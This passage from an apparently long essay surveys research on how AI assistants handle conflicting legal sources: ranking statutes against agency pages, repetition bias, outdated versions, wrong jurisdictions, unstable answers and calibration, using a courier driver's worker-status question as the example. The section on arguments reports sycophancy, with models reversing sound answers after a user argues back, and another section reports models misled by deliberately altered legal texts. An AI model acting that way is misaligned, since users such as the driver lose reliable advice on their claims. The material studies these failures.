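The Arizona error is harder to prevent because it looks reasonable. The Labor Department's new rule will replace the old text, so "outdated" is a natural label. Khatri and colleagues found that removing every date from the search results made no significant difference to accuracy, and concluded that models probably recognize old sources from wording such as "former" or "as of". A notice that the department is replacing its 2024 analysis contains similar wording. An assistant could be confident in this label and so not ask a stronger model for help. The assistant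 also needs to check whether the newer text changed the law or only the agency's interpretation of it.

Careful labeling doesn't help when the search misses California's test. If the remaining pages all say that control decides the matter, "no conflict" is an accurate label for them, and a stronger model reading the same pages would reach the same result. This may happen often. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) reports that in experiments on contracts, a search returned the relevant definition only 29% to 44% of the time. Statutes are probably easier to find than a clause in a private contract, but an assistant still has to know that something is missing.

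The assistant should therefore follow the procedure for finding a single definition before it compares any documents. If it finds a binding source, the wording and rank of that source will usually show what kind of disagreement remains. If it finds none, it has no basis for labeling the disagreement. Yes-or-no questions failed for Khatri and colleagues, so we shouldn't assume that smaller steps always help. But their questions were about how documents relate to one another, whereas a driver can tell the assistant which state they work in.

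### Where the positions part

If an assistant always knew which kind of disagreement it faced, the four positions would differ mainly on how much worse a wrong answer is than an unnecessary referral. Their other differences depend mostly on three questions about how models behave.

Giving one definition, or leaving a blog out of a list of views, is safe only if models can tell which source governs. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gives some reason for hope. In one of its tests, 11 of 13 models preferred information from both kinds of institution to information from both kinds of individual. That preference would help models discount a blogger, but it wouldn't help them choose between a statute and a fact sheet, which both come from institutions. If models can't separate those two, the case for deferring is stronger.

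If an assistant calls the Arizona driver an employee on Monday and a contractor on Tuesday, from the same documents, then a single answer would depend on chance. Setting out both readings would avoid that, but only if the assistant doesn't mistake its own inconsistency for a dispute in the law. A consistent answer can also be wrong. Wu and Xiao asked DeepSeek V4 Flash questions about terms without giving it the source's definitions. For 41% of the questions it first got wrong, it repeated the same wrong answer in all ten further attempts.

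Both deferring and classifying need some signal of when to stop and get help, and the model's own confidence is the easiest one to obtain. How useful it is varies by model. For most of the decision models that Khatri and colleagues tested, passing on the least confident quarter of questions worked better than passing on a random quarter. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions, one of the most accurate, it worked no better, so an assistant that relied on that model's confidence would have little basis for choosing which drivers to refer to someone else.

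## Whether models can tell which source governs

An assistant has to recognize which of the definitions a search returns is the one that governs. If the Sacramento driver claims overtime for October, the assistant has to see that a statute outweighs a fact sheet, that the version in force in October counts, and that California law applies. Researchers have tested parts of this ability, though mostly on models that newer ones have replaced.

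### A preference for official sources

When two pages conflict, the name of the publisher can sway a model. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert measured this effect in 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They wrote 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about invented people, buildings, products and so on. In one pair, two tables give different birth dates for a fictional Sarah Kim. One table might be labelled as coming from a civil registry and the other from a social media user. The model has to pick a date, but it can't know the answer from training because Sarah Kim doesn't exist, and the two dates are equally plausible.

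The researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to an answer, first without any sources and then with them:

source preference = probability with sources named − probability without

Suppose a model gives the 1986 date a probability of 52% when neither table names a source. If the table with that date carries the registry's name and the other carries the user's, the probability rises to 70%. The model's preference for the registry is the increase, 18 percentage points. Some models tend to pick whichever table comes first, so the researchers also ran every pair in the opposite order.

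The models generally ranked government sources first, newspapers second, and individuals last, whether private people or social media users. They also favored newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers. Most still chose a date when they could answer "Can't be answered", though nothing in the tables showed which date was right.

The preference for popular sources could be a problem for the driver if it extends to government bodies, which the experiment didn't test. A model might then favor the well-known federal Labor Department over a section of the California Labor Code.

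### When a weaker source appears twice

Schuster and colleagues then set one government source against social media users who agreed with each other, or against one user whose table appeared twice. The middle column shows how much each arrangement shifted the models' source preference on average, compared with showing each source once.

| Arrangement | Shift in preference | Side the models favored |
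|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with a separate table | 33.9 points | The users |
| One user, same table shown twice | 30.0 points | The user |
| Two users named above a single table | 6.2 points | The government |

Repeated text influenced the models far more than agreement between sources did. Two users who shared one table had little effect, but a single user whose table appeared twice could reverse the preference for government sources in all 13 models.

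This matters for a search about contractors, because many law firms and payroll companies publish pages that paraphrase the same control test. If five of those pages come back with one copy of California's ABC test, the model may side with the pages, although no number of them can outweigh a statute. (The experiment used identical tables, so the effect of paraphrases could be weaker.)

The researchers told models to assess the credibility of each source and added that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice". The models moved back toward government sources, but in most cases not enough to restore their original ranking.

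### Training a model to ignore repetition

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a narrow task, worked better. The researchers used Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models in the study, and kept an unchanged copy of it as a "teacher". The teacher saw a conflict with each table once. The "student" saw the same conflict with one table repeated, and training pushed it to give the same probabilities as the teacher. To keep the student's other preferences intact, training also pushed it to match the teacher when nothing repeated:

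loss = 0.2 × (difference from teacher without repetition) + 0.8 × (difference from teacher with repetition)

This loss is weighted to train the student mainly to ignore repetition. A short final stage of training used only the comparison without repetition. The training examples had newspapers and private people as sources, while the test used governments and social media users, so the student couldn't succeed by memorizing which kinds of source to trust.

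The table shows the results when the researchers combined fine-tuning with a prompt to consider credibility. All figures are in points.

| Conflict | Effect of repetition | Preference for government without repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Government against a table with no source | 45.9 before, 9.6 after | 29.6 before, 21.5 after |
| Government against a social media user | 33.2 before, 7.2 after | 3.4 before, 9.1 after |

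When a government source conflicted with an unsourced table, the method reduced the effect of repetition by 79%, but the model also lost more than a quarter of its preference for the government source. When the conflict was with a social media user, that preference grew slightly. Nobody knows whether the method would work as well on a much larger model.

Removing duplicate pages before the model reads them would be simpler, and Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that it would have solved the problem in their experiment. Removing duplicates is harder on the open web, where pages copy one another loosely. It could also discard useful evidence. If two courts independently adopt the same reading of a statute, their agreement should count in favor of that reading.

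### "Government" is not a legal rank

A model that was never swayed by repetition and always preferred government sources could still give the driver the wrong definition, because California's Labor Code, the federal six-factor rule and the Labor Department's fact sheet are all government sources.

The publisher's name can even mislead a model about which source governs. FindLaw, a commercial website, reproduces the federal tax regulation on who counts as an employee, while the nonbinding fact sheet is on the Labor Department's own site. A model that judged sources by their publisher would rank the fact sheet above the regulation.

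Agencies also make mistakes about statutes. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) came close to testing a statute against an agency's summary of it. The study used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance, with answers taken from a comparison of state laws that the Labor Department's lawyers spend more than six months compiling each year. The researchers put the questions to STARA, a tool that reads state codes and attaches the relevant definitions and cross-references to each provision before a language model evaluates it.

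STARA agreed with the department 83% of the time. But when the researchers checked the disagreements against the statutes, the department turned out to have missed many provisions, and STARA's accuracy rose to 92%. For example, the department listed ten states that run or authorize programs letting unemployed people start a business while they collect benefits. STARA found nine of these and five more. One of the five was California, which has a law authorizing such a program but doesn't run one. An assistant that trusted the department's list over the California code would wrongly tell an unemployed driver that the state has no such law.

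Two commercial tools did much worse. Westlaw AI scored 58% and Lexis+ AI scored 64%, while answering "yes" to every question would have scored 50%. The two tools' scores may be somewhat too low, because the researchers, some of whom had helped build STARA, corrected the answer key only where STARA disagreed with it.

STARA reads only statutes, so it never had to choose between a statute and an agency's page. None of the studies here tests the driver's most basic problem of rank by giving a model a statute and an agency's page that conflict and checking which one it follows.

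A correct answer wouldn't prove that the model had chosen the right source either. Liao (2026), in *Knowing the Form, Not the Function*, gave four models 238 questions from Taiwan's bar exam without asking them to cite anything. In criminal law, between 24% and 42% of valid responses, depending on the model, gave the right answer without citing the governing provision. Another 15% to 22% cited the provision but got the answer wrong. Similarly, an assistant might weigh the federal factors and correctly conclude that the Sacramento driver is an employee under California law, but the same reasoning could give the wrong answer for a driver with a different rate of pay or a shorter history with the company.

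### When one law changes another

Even when both texts are binding, an assistant has to work out how the newer one affects the older one. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 1,127 multiple-choice questions about European Union law. Each question concerns two acts, one of which changes the other's effect, for example by repealing, correcting or completing it, or by extending its validity.

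One question concerns which rules governed catches of two fish, herring and saithe, on December 30, 1983. A new regulation had replaced the quotas for saithe, but an older one still governed herring. A tempting wrong option applies the new regulation to both. The driver's case has the same structure because the Labor Department's 2026 rule replaces its earlier reading of the federal wage statute but does not change tax law or California law.

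The models answered under three conditions: from memory, with the true texts of both acts, and with texts that another model had altered to suggest a wrong option. In the fishing example, the altered version added "UNIFORM" to the title, inserted a clause applying the regulation to all voyages, and moved the provisions on herring. The prompt included a warning that details might be incomplete or misleading. For comparison, the researchers ran a similar test on medical exam questions from the MedQA benchmark. The table gives accuracy in percent.

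| Model | Law: memory | Law: true texts | Law: altered texts | Medicine: memory | Medicine: helpful texts | Medicine: altered texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 43.7 | 79.8 | 17.7 | 64.1 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 50.1 | 86.1 | 20.3 | 67.3 | 68.1 | 18.9 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 46.7 | 68.0 | 31.8 | 62.6 | 63.7 | 11.9 |
| Mistral-3 14B | 53.4 | 87.3 | 19.5 | 67.6 | 68.8 | 13.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 53.9 | 88.4 | 13.7 | 80.7 | 82.9 | 51.5 |
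| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6 | 92.5 | 13.4 | 84.1 | 86.4 | 54.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5 | 97.5 | 14.0 | 86.9 | 89.7 | 18.8 |

The true texts raised accuracy in law by 21 to 36 points, and with them the best model answered almost every question correctly. This is encouraging for the driver, because an assistant that has both the old text and the new one can probably identify what the new one replaced. In medicine, the extra texts added 3 points at most, partly because the models already answered more of the questions correctly without them.

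The altered texts sharply lowered the models' scores. In law, six of the seven models scored below the roughly 25% expected from guessing among four options. Altering only a fifth of the material lowered GPT-OSS 20B's score to about 36%.

Molfetta and colleagues conclude that models are more easily misled in law than in medicine, and that larger models are more easily misled than smaller ones. Their results support both claims only weakly. With altered texts, four of the seven models did worse in medicine than in law, and only the two GPT-OSS models did much better in medicine. The larger Qwen model resisted the altered texts slightly better than the smaller one, and the two GPT-OSS models were nearly tied. Llama resisted best in law, but it also gained least from the true texts. It may simply have relied less on the documents, whether true or altered.

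The altered texts were also false copies of binding sources, not lower-ranking sources, and a lawyer with a false copy of a regulation could go wrong too. So the experiment shows how strongly models follow their documents, but gives little evidence about whether they can rank them. For the driver, the more likely danger is an old copy of a statute, or a web page that describes Proposition 22 without mentioning that it covers only app-based work. A model that follows such a page closely could tell a courier company's driver that they are a contractor.

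Multiple-choice scores can also overstate a model's ability. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 87% on general law questions, but it still scored 65% when the researchers hid the question and showed only the options. It scored 52% when they replaced the right answer with "None of the provided options is correct". Demir found a similar problem in models that chose a court holding even when the right one was missing.

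### The wrong version of the right law

A model can also find the right statute but use the wrong version. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tested five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek and studied two opposite errors. Models applied rules that a legislature had since replaced and preferred newer rules when the events fell under older ones.

Web search helped with this, but not reliably. On questions about past events, models with search strongly favored recent law. An app driver who asks about expenses from October 2020 could therefore get an answer based on Proposition 22, which didn't take effect until that December. Results were better with a stricter system that took the date of the events from the question and filtered the legal texts by that date before the model answered.

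Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026), in *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, tested eleven models, including several leading commercial ones, on questions about French tax law. The models averaged 2.7% when they searched a collection of current laws and 98.3% when they used a purpose-built search tool that covered every version. The low score is mostly due to the study's design. The researchers had picked questions that the models couldn't answer from memory, and the current text contained the answer to only one. The high score is more informative because it shows that models could use an old version once the search had found it.

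### The wrong country or state

The question "Am I an employee?" doesn't specify a place, so an assistant has to ask for one or assume one. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, tested which country's rules seven models assume. They wrote 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as "Minimum wage setting mechanisms", in English and Chinese. The models answered each prompt with no instruction, with an instruction to be helpful and concise, and with an instruction to "give only one answer". A bilingual annotator labeled which country's rules each of the 2,520 responses described.

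The table shows averages across the seven models. The last column combines responses that covered several countries with those that stayed general.

| Language and instruction | United States | China | Another country | Several or none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, no instruction | 24% | 4% | 1% | 72% |
| English, only one answer | 75% | 1% | 16% | 9% |
| Chinese, no instruction | 1% | 51% | 0% | 48% |
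| Chinese, only one answer | 2% | 53% | 1% | 43% |

All seven models, four from American companies and three from Chinese ones, leaned the same way. Without special instructions, about half of the answers in Chinese described China's rules. A driver in Sacramento who finds Chinese easier to read could therefore get a fluent explanation of Chinese labor law, and may not recognize the mistake if they are new to the United States.

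In the English results, asking for one answer tripled the share of responses about the United States, although the prompts gave the models no new information about where the user lived. Training an assistant to be direct and give a single definition could have the same effect, unless the assistant also asks where the driver works or states the scope of its answer, for example by beginning with "Under California law". Wang and Suresh recommend either approach.

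The prompts were phrases without personal details, whereas a real driver might mention dollars or a city. A second annotator relabeled 150 responses and agreed on 83%. None of the prompts were about worker status, and the labels didn't record which American state an answer assumed.

Naming the state doesn't fully solve the problem. Feng (2026), in *Right Number, Wrong State?*, asked two much newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, for income limits in Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. Each question named a state and a date and specified which limit it meant. The 153 questions covered three limits for each of the 50 states and the District of Columbia, and each model answered every question twice.

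Accuracy was between 48% and 68% for the limits on pregnant women and infants, but only 21% to 28% for parents. Some of the wrong answers were right for another state. For one Indiana limit, for example, Claude gave 218%, which is Kentucky's. (The figures are percentages of the federal poverty level.)

These mix-ups are hard to count because a wrong answer can match both another state's figure and an old figure from the right state. When asked about parents in Oklahoma, Claude answered 41%, which is Iowa's current figure but was also Oklahoma's in 2018. If every match with another state counted, Claude would have 37 repeated mix-ups and GPT 47. After Feng excluded figures that the right state had used in earlier years or could report in another form, Claude had 10 and GPT had 25. Claude more often gave the right state's figure from the wrong year, which it did on 22 questions.

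The models had no search tool and did little or no reasoning. A matching number also doesn't prove that the model took it from the other state. But if models mix up legal tests in the same way, the driver could lose a good claim. New Jersey also has an ABC test, and a company there can satisfy part B by showing that the work is done away from all its places of business. A courier company might argue that parcel delivery meets that condition. California's test has no such alternative, so an assistant that applied New Jersey's could wrongly tell the Sacramento driver that the company passes part B.

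### Settling rank and date before the model writes

Nobody has run most of these tests on the strongest models of late 2026. The experiments on source preference used open models with at most 72 billion parameters, and the European test kept reasoning effort low. An assistant that searches, opens the statute itself and reasons for several minutes may well notice that five blogs are copying one another, or that a fact sheet ends with a disclaimer that it isn't binding. The results so far can't confirm this. *CrossLex* (2026), a newer test, covers 55 legal issues under Chinese, Californian and German law, including labor law, and treats confusion between jurisdictions as one of its main kinds of error. It doesn't fill the gap, because it compares rules across jurisdictions rather than a statute with an agency's account of it.

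Developers can also use explicit rules to make some of these decisions instead of leaving them to the model. *Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents* (2026) describes a system whose rules determine which version is in force and whom it covers before a model writes anything. On 200 questions about a collection of some 73,000 documents, the system scored 97.7, while a standard hosted search service scored 88.1. The system's developers used their own benchmark, and the standard service's score suggests that it already handled most questions well.

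A developer could handle legal rank the same way by extending the authority labels in *LawCompass* to agency pages, including the six-factor rule. For the driver's claim, the system would also need the place and date of the work, Sacramento in October, which only the driver can supply.

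## Whether a model's own reading is stable and its confidence deserved

An assistant can find the governing text and still not know how its words apply. Part B of California's test depends on the "usual course" of a company's business, but it may be unclear whether that includes delivery for a furniture shop. The assistant's answer is little use to the driver unless it would give the same answer tomorrow and is usually right when it says "probably".

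### The dispute over generative interpretation

Lawyers have argued since 2024 about whether judges should use language models to interpret legal texts. Kevin Newsom, the judge who asked ChatGPT about the trampoline, wanted the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". He argues that models learn from a wide range of writing, from novels to comment threads, so they can predict how people normally use a word. He adds that they are far cheaper than a survey, and that judges can already choose a dictionary that suits them, usually without explaining why, whereas a judge who publishes the questions and the chatbot's answers shows everyone the method.

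Newsom tried again later that year in a robbery case. A longer prison sentence depended on whether a cashier facing a gun had been "physically restrained". Newsom asked three chatbots the same question ten times each. The answers varied in wording but consistently required some kind of tangible force, and Newsom took this consistency as a good sign.

The law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman had already made a broader case in *Generative Interpretation* (2024). Part of their argument is that many courts lack the resources for long disputes over what a contract means. In one example, a prenuptial agreement counted the years of marriage until a spouse filed for divorce. The wife had filed, withdrawn and filed again years later, and millions of dollars depended on which filing counted. When Arbel and Hoffman looked at the probabilities that OpenAI's davinci-003 gave to the possible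 next words in its answer, "second" had 94.72% and "first" had 0.68%. They don't propose giving models the final say, and they accept that the methods need more testing.

In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026) asked a later OpenAI model the same question, and "first" was more than twice as likely as "second". The result also depended on how the model phrased its sentence. In "the ___ filing", "first" was twice as likely, but in "the date of the ___ filing", "second" was five times as likely. When the researchers offered the two dates as multiple-choice options, the model almost always picked option A, whichever date that was.

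They call this a reliability gap, and describe an "epistemic gap" that would remain even if every model gave the same answer. The 94.72% figure is the chance that a certain word comes next in a certain sentence. Nobody has shown that it matches the share of English speakers who would read the agreement that way, or the chance that a court would.

Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, also doubt that models measure ordinary meaning. They argue that the training text isn't a fair sample of everyday language, and that companies train chatbots to please users rather than to describe usage accurately. They also show how a judge could get a preferred answer without meaning to. Ministral 8B, a small open model, answered Newsom's exact question by saying that installing the trampoline can be landscaping. When the researchers added "If not,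 what would you call it?", it answered that the work typically isn't landscaping. Waldon and colleagues would let judges use models to look for arguments they had missed, but would have the judges do the interpreting themselves.

The critics' examples rely heavily on weak or old models. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were less sensitive to the order of the options, although swapping the names Mark and Jennie between the spouses raised their rate of direct answers from about 20% to about 50%. In an experiment that Waldon and colleagues describe, Thomas Lee and Jesse Egbert asked ChatGPT the trampoline question 100 times. Its answers were inconsistent but never a flat no: it gave a plain yes 68 times, a yes outside the traditional sense 18 times, and a yes under certain conditions 14 times. The epistemic gap is the more lasting objection, because a newer model doesn't close it.

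### The same question, twenty times

In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) tested consistency on a much larger scale. They took 500 federal appeals decisions in which one judge dissented and had OpenAI's o1 model summarize each in five paragraphs: three on the facts and one on each side's best arguments. They changed the names to make the cases harder for models to recognize. Then they asked three models which side should win, repeating each question 20 times in identical words with the randomness setting at zero.

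They called a model unstable on a question if even one of the 20 answers differed from the rest.

| Model | Unstable questions | Answers that agreed with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% | 46.4% |

A legal expert who read pairs of opposite answers found no unsound analysis. The model had just weighed the arguments differently. A driver who got one such answer could not tell from its quality that the next run might reverse it.

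Claude 3.5 Sonnet was stable on almost nine questions in ten, but it agreed with the courts barely more than half the time. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme report that Claude and GPT-4o did slightly better than chance. They calculate a margin of error of about one point by treating all 10,000 answers from a model as independent, but a model's 20 answers to the same question are mostly the same. If each question counts once, the margin is over four points, and none of the three models clearly differs from chance.

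All of these models are now obsolete. The researchers also tried o1, an early reasoning model, on 50 of the questions, and its answers were unstable on 14. A review of the field in *Silicon Formalism* (2026) still cites the 2025 figures, and nobody seems to have repeated the full test on the strongest models of late 2026.

### Rewording the question

Users word the same question differently. One driver asks "Am I an employee?" and another asks "I'm not an employee, right?" *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2026) measured how such changes affect models' answers, using 138 short insurance disputes. In one, a minor accident damages the GPS unit in Steve's car, and the policy covers "car accessories". The researchers asked 15 models, in nine wordings, whether the policy covered the loss. Some wordings put "no" before "yes", some asked whether the model agreed or disagreed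 with a statement, and some offered options A and B.

Each model was tested on each dispute, which gives 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. All nine wordings led to the same conclusion in only nine of these combinations, five of which came from GPT-4, the strongest model in the test. But in 120 of the 138 disputes, seven or eight of GPT-4's nine answers agreed.

This is partly a test of awkward grammar. "Do you disagree with the following statement: John is not covered" would confuse many people too. But even without the four wordings that caused the most trouble, the answers were unanimous only 33% of the time.

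To check whether the models' probabilities follow what ordinary speakers think, the researchers also compared them with an earlier survey in which about 30 Americans had judged each dispute. GPT-4 did best. With the most favorable wording and a cutoff the researchers chose after seeing the survey results, its probabilities matched the majority view in 83% of disputes. Always answering "covered" would have matched it in 61%. In one dispute, a sculptor's bathtub cracked and leaked paint through the floor, and the policy covered water damage from an "internal source". GPT-4 strongly favored coverage, but only 17% of people did.

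Purushothama and colleagues chose models with little training beyond predicting text and following instructions, because Newsom's argument relies on the amount of text that models learn from. Their results count against that argument but can't show how a current reasoning model would handle the same nine wordings.

### When someone argues back

A driver may also paste in a letter from the courier company's lawyer and ask whether it changes anything. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) studied how much arguments sway newer models. It used 15 cases on which appeal judges in the United States, England and Wales, or Ireland had disagreed. Four models acting as advocates wrote 1,200 arguments, and 20 model setups acted as judges. Each judge read the facts and one argument for each side, written by different advocates.

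The advocates swapped sides at random, so a judge that ignored their skill would let each win about half the time. The researchers define persuadability for a pair of advocates as the distance from that even split:

persuadability = |wins for A − wins for B| ÷ (2 × number of trials)

If one advocate wins 75% of the time, the score is 0.25. The table gives results for five of the judges, with the scores for the strongest and weakest advocates converted to win rates.

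| Judge | Gave its usual answer when it saw no arguments | Strongest advocate beat weakest | Result changed when the sides swapped order | Changed its answer after a reply arguing the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 73% | 18% | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Pro or 3.1 Pro | 92% | 67% | 11% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 93% | 72% | 17% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-chat 3.1 | 92% | 90% | 16% | 59% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 72% | 63% | 58% | 77% |

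The first column of results comes closest to repeating the 20-run test on newer models. It suggests that the larger models have become fairly steady on hard cases, but it covers only 15 cases and measures something different. A model could give its usual answer 93% of the time and still count as unstable on many questions under the 2025 definition.

A judge should be open to better arguments, and the content of the arguments did have some effect. In each of eight comparisons, an advocate model that had seen a summary of the real arguments in the case won more often than the same model without the summary, though usually by a small margin. But it is hard to say what makes an argument "better" here, since two law graduates who compared 180 pairs of arguments agreed on only 100 of them.

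Changing an answer when the arguments are reordered is harder to excuse, because their order has no legal significance. Low persuadability can also be misleading. GPT-5 nano appeared the least swayed by skilled advocates, but its answer changed more than half the time when the sides swapped places, so it was probably choosing close to randomly.

The last column is closest to the driver's situation, because the model had already given an answer and then read a message arguing against it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer in 55% of these trials, but in only 11% of trials where the same kind of argument appeared in a fresh conversation. Suttle and Lillis connect this with sycophancy, the tendency of models to side with the user. Pasting in the company's letter could therefore make the model reverse a sound answer. Asking again in a new chat, with both sides' arguments included, would be a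 better test.

*Judge AI* (2026) repeated an experiment on legal judging with newer models, including GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Gemini 3 Pro. Sympathy for a party never influenced the model in the original experiment, but it influenced several of the newer ones, and the effect varied from model to model.

### Calibration and the Brier score

The driver also needs to know how far to trust a stable answer. If an assistant is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

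The Brier score compares confidence with correctness for each answer, where *p* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't:

Brier score = (*p* − *y*)²

Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible score. Suppose an assistant tells drivers four things, all of which the law settles:

| Statement | *p* | *y* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Sacramento courier driver is an employee under California wage law. | 0.95 | 1 | 0.0025 |
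| Federal income tax uses the right-to-control test. | 0.80 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Proposition 22 covers an app driver's expenses from October 2020. | 0.90 | 0 | 0.81 |
| The Labor Department's fact sheet binds judges. | 0.60 | 0 | 0.36 |

The average is 0.30, which is worse than the 0.25 an assistant would have scored by attaching 50% confidence to every statement. Most of the error comes from the confident mistake about Proposition 22. At 55% confidence, that statement would have scored 0.30 instead of 0.81, and the average would have fallen to 0.18.

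Squaring the difference makes honesty the best policy. If an answer has a true chance *q* of being correct, the score it can expect is:

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The assistant controls only *p*, and the total is lowest when *p* equals *q*. Raising *p* above *q* to sound authoritative, or lowering it below *q* to seem modest, makes the expected score worse.

Calibration alone doesn't make confidence useful. An assistant that is right 75% of the time and gives every answer 75% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but a user can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. An assistant that can tell them apart gets a lower, and therefore better, Brier score by assigning confidence near 100% to the right answers and near zero to the wrong ones.

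### Ignorance and unsettled law

The formula also separates two reasons for doubt. When the law is settled, the answer is already right or wrong, so *q* is 1 or 0, *q*(1 − *q*) is 0, and any penalty comes from what the assistant doesn't know. When the law is unsettled, even an assistant that knew everything knowable would have some doubt. If a court has a 60% chance of adopting a reading, a perfect forecaster would say 60% and still average a penalty of 0.24.

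Models sometimes get settled law wrong. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) tested nine model configurations on cases governed by either the old or the new version of a statute. All nine scored above 70% when the new version governed and below 25% when the old one did. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model, got 41% of the old-law cases right at low reasoning and 33% at maximum. These cases had right answers, so the errors came from the models' ignorance rather than from unsettled law.

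An assistant can quickly resolve its uncertainty only when it lacks information that already exists. If it is unsure whether it has the version of California's test that was in force in October, it can search for it. But if the Arizona driver asks how much weight each federal factor carries, no search will help until a court rules or Congress amends the statute. So "I couldn't confirm which version applied" and "no binding ruling settles this" mean different things, though an assistant might report 60% confidence in both cases.

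Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's data suggest that a model's instability mostly doesn't reveal which kind of doubt lies behind it. If unsettled law caused the instability, all three models should have been unstable on the same questions. All three were unstable on only 24 of the 500 questions, compared with about 12 expected by chance, and the correlations in stability between models were weak, from 0.12 to 0.18. Much of the instability therefore came from the particular model, although every question in the set was hard, and a comparison of hard questions with easy ones might show a stronger pattern.

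### What "60%" could mean

When the law is unsettled, a percentage needs an explanation. An assistant that tells the Arizona driver "60% employee" could mean any of these:

- a named court has a 60% chance of ruling that the driver is an employee;
- 60% of judges would rule that way;
- 60% of ordinary speakers would call this driver an employee;
- the model gives that answer in 60% of its runs.

The chance in a named court is the most useful figure for someone deciding whether to sue, and events can prove it right or wrong. The share of runs describes only the model, and ordinary speakers' opinions matter less because courts have developed their own test for this word.

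Even when the court is named, the driver's chance of winning depends on both which definition the court adopts and how likely the driver is to win under it. Suppose the assistant estimates a 70% chance that the court will give no factor priority and a 30% chance that it will put control and opportunity for profit first. It also estimates that the driver has a 50% chance of winning under the first approach and a 10% chance under the second. The driver's overall chance is then 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 38%. Reporting only the 70% would make the driver's claim sound much stronger than it is.

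To check such forecasts, researchers need cases with known outcomes. Split decisions are an obvious source because competent judges disagreed about them, but they are an imperfect test. A 2–1 vote shows only how three particular judges voted once, and another panel might have ruled the other way. A dissent also doesn't mean that the odds were even. If the court had an 80% chance of ruling for the worker but ruled for the company, a forecast of 80% was still correct, though only a large set of similar forecasts could show that.

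The summaries are also a problem because the models saw only five paragraphs, which o1 had written under instructions to make both sides equally strong, while the judges had the full record. Balancing the arguments may have removed whatever decided the case. That could explain why the models agreed with one another 70% to 79% of the time but with the courts only about half the time. The set also leaves out state-law disputes that reached federal court because the parties came from different states, so it is of little use for assessing California's test.

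The outcome of a case can also change the law it is used to measure. An appeals court's ruling settles the question for the trial courts below it, even if its judges were divided. A forecast for the next driver should then be close to certain, although the case still looks "hard" in the dataset.

### Confidence in words

Assistants rarely state their confidence as a percentage unless someone asks. They sometimes write "probably" or "I believe", but most often they don't indicate their confidence at all. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether such words can be trusted in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* They had people rate how confident thousands of hedged sentences sounded, from 0 to 100, and trained a small model to predict the ratings, so that they could convert the wording of any answer into a number.

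They then compared that number with accuracy on short factual questions, such as how old a pianist was when the Reagans invited him to play at the White House. One measure, calibration error, groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, giving larger groups more weight. The other is the chance that a correct answer sounds more confident than a wrong one, where 0.5 means that the wording doesn't help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

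| Model | Calibration error: plain question | Calibration error: told to hedge if unsure | Right answers sound surer: plain question | Right answers sound surer: told to hedge if unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.57 |

When the prompt contained only the question, the models' confidence and accuracy differed by about 50 points on average. Adding an instruction to hedge when unsure helped Claude Sonnet 4 a great deal. It hardly helped GPT-5, though GPT-5 expressed its uncertainty better when it had more time to reason. An ordinary user won't think to ask for hedging, so the developer would have to build in the instruction or train the model to hedge by default.

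Asking a model the same question several times and checking whether the answers mean the same thing gave the best results overall, but it takes several times as much computation. Similarly, *Place Matters* (2025) asked each legal question ten times and recorded how often the most common answer came back, as a possible way to detect invented law. Repeated questioning can't catch a mistake that the model makes every time, as DeepSeek V4 Flash did with many terms in Wu and Xiao's test.

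There is much less evidence on legal questions. Tao and colleagues asked about general knowledge and Demir asked about court holdings, and every question in both studies had one right answer. Neither included a question like the Arizona driver's, where the honest answer is a forecast.

Readers also interpret the same words differently. Tao and colleagues point out that people could reasonably take "I believe the answer is apple" to mean 30% or 70% confidence. A driver who reads "you may have a claim" as 30% might let a deadline pass, while one who reads it as 70% might pay a lawyer. The driver is less likely to misread "A court could go either way, because you set your own prices but have worked for one company for years," which also gives them a reason to check.

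## How to cite sources that disagree

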